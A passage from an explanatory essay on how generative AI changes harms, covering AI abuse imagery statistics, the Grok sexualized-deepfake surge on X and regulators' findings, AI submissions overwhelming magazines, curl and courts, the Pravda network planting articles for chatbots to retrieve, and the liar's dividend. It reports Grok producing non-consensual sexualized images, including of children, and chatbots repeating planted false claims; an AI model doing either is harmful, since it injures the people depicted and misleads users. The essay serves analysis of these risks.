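| AI-generated videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| Reports containing realistic AI imagery | 193 | 491 | – |
| Children's reports of imagery of themselves that they believed was faked | – | 397 | 420 |

AI-generated videos increased the most. AI video tools improved greatly in 2025, so this is what we would expect if technical difficulty had been limiting production. Of these videos, 65% were in the most severe category under UK law, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos the charity saw that year.

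But the number of still images fell by about a third in 2025, although making them did not get harder. The charity counts what its analysts find, which also depends on where they look and what offenders share. It can't count images that people make and keep to themselves. The children's reports are closer to a count of victims, but they include pictures edited without AI, and more children may have learned that they can report fakes.

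### What happened when Grok made it easy

On 23 and 24 December 2025, the social network X added a button that let users edit pictures on the site, including pictures of other people, with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) collects several estimates of how many sexualized images Grok then made. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about 3 million between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. News reports put the total at 1.8 million over roughly the same period. The Canadian regulator did not endorse either number.

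Grok's account on X had been able to edit pictures since about April 2025, so the surge did not come from a new ability. The button made editing easier. Users could also see, in public threads, the pictures others had requested from the account, which probably led some to make similar requests.

On 8 January xAI blocked such requests to the account and limited its image generation to paying users. It extended the block to its other Grok services on 14 January. AI Forensics, a non-profit group, examined more than 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January and found that over half showed people in minimal clothing. On 13 and 14 January, the share in its sample was close to 10%. Minimal clothing is a rough measure of the harm, since some of the people may have agreed to the pictures. The public outcry may also have deterred some users, and others may have moved to different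 tools. Still, the drop suggests that restricting production can quickly reduce this harm on a large platform.

Canada's privacy regulator found in June 2026 that X and xAI had broken privacy law by making sexualized images of people without their valid consent. The companies replied that users bear the main responsibility for what they generate. According to the regulator, xAI had rated the occasional creation of such images as a "low" risk and had not considered that many users might make them. The companies refused to suspend the image tool but agreed to independent audits. The regulator still considers the case unresolved because the companies have not shown that their new safeguards work. It can't order them to do anything, according to its news release, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026).

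Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened its own investigation in January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated in mid-October, lists the case as open, with no provisional findings. The European Union also opened an investigation in January, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

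The main limits on this harm are now access to a tool that will make the images and the number of people who want them. Neither is a downstream limit, so the supply-side model predicts this case much better than the bottleneck model.

### Institutions that have to read everything

A social media user can scroll past a dull post, but an editor, a judge or a software maintainer has to look at a submission before rejecting it. Limited attention protects the public from propaganda because most of it goes unread, but it causes harm in reviewing submissions because bad ones take up time that good ones need.

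Suppose a magazine can read 1,000 stories a month and receives 700 from human writers. It can also receive 300 machine-written stories without leaving anything unread. Beyond that, if the editors can't tell the two kinds apart without reading them, the number of human stories they read is

*gR*/(*g* + *j*),

where *g* is the number of human stories, *j* the number of machine-written ones and *R* the number the editors can read. With 500 machine-written stories, 117 human ones go unread. With 5,000, 577 do. The magazine may not publish a single machine-written story in either case.

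*Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that pays its writers, had this problem soon after ChatGPT came out. By 20 February 2023 it had received about 1,200 submissions that month, and its editor, Neil Clarke, had identified about 500 of them as machine-written. He closed submissions and reopened them the following month. He rejected charging a fee because it would also drive away legitimate authors.

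The makers of curl had a similar experience with reports of security flaws. Since 2019, they had paid more than $100,000 for reports of 87 confirmed flaws. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments in January 2026. He wrote that over 15% of reports used to describe a real flaw, but fewer than 5% had since the start of 2025. He had earlier said that each report occupied three or four people for at least half an hour. At an hour and a half per report, finding one real flaw used to take about 10 hours of work and now took 30.

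Ending the payments should discourage people from sending false reports, but it also removes a reason for skilled researchers to look for flaws. Better AI may not solve the problem either, because a correct report takes maintainers longer to deal with than a false one they can quickly dismiss.

Courts, by contrast, can't easily stop accepting filings. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of cases in which someone relied on material invented by AI, usually citations to judgments that don't exist. It passed 1,000 cases in 2026. Most of these people probably trusted the software and didn't intend to mislead anyone, but opposing lawyers and judges still had to look for the invented judgments.

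Public consultations were vulnerable to fake comments before modern chatbots. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Many used the same few templates, which helped investigators group them. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to health insurance in Idaho, more than half of all those submitted. He then told officials and withdrew them. In a test, people could tell his comments from human ones only about half the time, no better than guessing. So AI increases the difficulty of sorting fake comments from real ones more than it increases the number someone can send.

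Li and colleagues reviewed 499 incidents and added a category for this kind of harm, "overburdening ecosystems", because they had not found it in earlier lists of AI harms.

The harm can also reach people who never use AI-generated content. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, model a market in which every buyer's satisfaction falls by

*β* ln(1 + *ηD*),

where *D* is the amount of AI content, *β* is how much the clutter bothers people and *η* is a scaling factor. Someone who buys only human work pays this penalty too, because good work becomes harder to find. If *β* is low, cheaper AI content makes people better off overall. Above a certain threshold, it makes them worse off even though prices fall. Nobody has measured *β* for a real market, so the model can't say which side of the threshold any of them is on.

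All these institutions are limited by the time people have to read submissions. Success per attempt falls, as the bottleneck model predicts, but total harm rises instead of staying level. The supply-side model therefore fits these cases better, at least until an institution stops accepting submissions or finds a quick way to sort them.

### Websites written for chatbots

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media posts in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated in early 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Yet NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that the network's English-language site had only about 1,000 visitors a month. Both organizations suspect that the articles are meant mainly for chatbots, which may learn from them in training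 or find them in a web search.

NewsGuard tested this in March 2025 by asking ten chatbots about 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to the network's articles. But only a third of the questions were neutral. Another third assumed the claim was true, and the rest asked for content that would spread it.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found much less. Four chatbots gave 416 answers to questions about Russian disinformation. 5% repeated a false claim and 8% referred to the network's sites, usually with a warning that the source was unreliable or disputed. Most of these references appeared in answers to narrow questions that reputable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers concluded that gaps in the available sources explain the results better than successful manipulation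 does.

The two explanations are compatible, because an operator can deliberately fill a gap. A chatbot can already find hundreds of good articles about a well-reported battle, so an operator should achieve little by adding a thousand more. But a single article about an obscure rumour may be the only one there is to find. Cheap content therefore helps an operator mainly by covering more subjects. The network mostly copies and translates existing material, so it gains little from generative AI even in this respect.

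A later NewsGuard audit, which covered false claims from many sources, found that chatbots repeated them in 35% of responses in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Part of the increase came from chatbots attempting questions they would previously have declined. The share of questions they declined fell from 31% to zero, and among the questions they did answer, the rate of repeating false claims rose only from about 26% to 35%. Newer models may perform differently.

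The limiting step is whether a chatbot retrieves the planted article and treats it as reliable. Someone also has to ask about the subject and believe the answer, and few people ask about obscure rumours. The bottleneck model therefore fits this case better than the supply-side model, even though a machine reads the article first. It would fit less well if chatbots began to include such claims in answers to common questions.

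### Real evidence dismissed as fake

In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally near Detroit was made with AI. The photograph was real, and thousands of people had attended the rally. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit of such denials the liar's dividend. The liar doesn't have to make any fakes, because other people's fakes make the excuse plausible.

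Suppose politicians deny every fake video of a scandal and one in five real ones. If 1% of such videos are fake, a denied video is still 95% likely to be real. If 20% are fake, a denied video is only 44% likely to be real. Denying a video takes no more effort in the second case, but a sensible voter then has good reason to doubt the video.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested whether such denials work. In five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, participants read about real scandals involving politicians or watched videos of them. Some then saw the politician dismiss the story as misinformation. This raised support for the politician more than saying nothing or apologizing did when participants had read about the scandal, but it made little or no difference when they had watched a video.

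The researchers ran these experiments between 2020 and 2022, before anyone could easily make realistic video with AI. People now have much better reason to doubt what they see, so the video result may no longer hold. The text result is probably more durable, because people could invent written quotations long before AI.

Warnings can also create doubt without anyone seeing a fake. In two experiments by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), warnings about deepfakes made people more likely to disbelieve real political videos but did not help them recognize fake ones. The size of the liar's dividend may therefore depend more on how common people think fakes are than on how many exist. If so, a few famous fakes could cause most of the harm, and additional fakes might add little.

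Other evidence can disprove a claim that a recording is fake. In 2023, Tesla's lawyers argued in a lawsuit over a fatal crash that recorded statements by Elon Musk about the safety of its cars might be deepfakes. The judge called the argument "deeply troubling" and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath about whether he had made the statements. But voters can't question a politician under oath, and a video filmed by the only witness to a beating may have no other evidence to support it.

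This harm is now limited by how plausible a denial sounds and whether other evidence contradicts it. The supply-side model correctly predicts that better and cheaper fakes make the problem worse, but the harm can't be measured by counting fakes or the people they deceive, because it comes from people rejecting something true.
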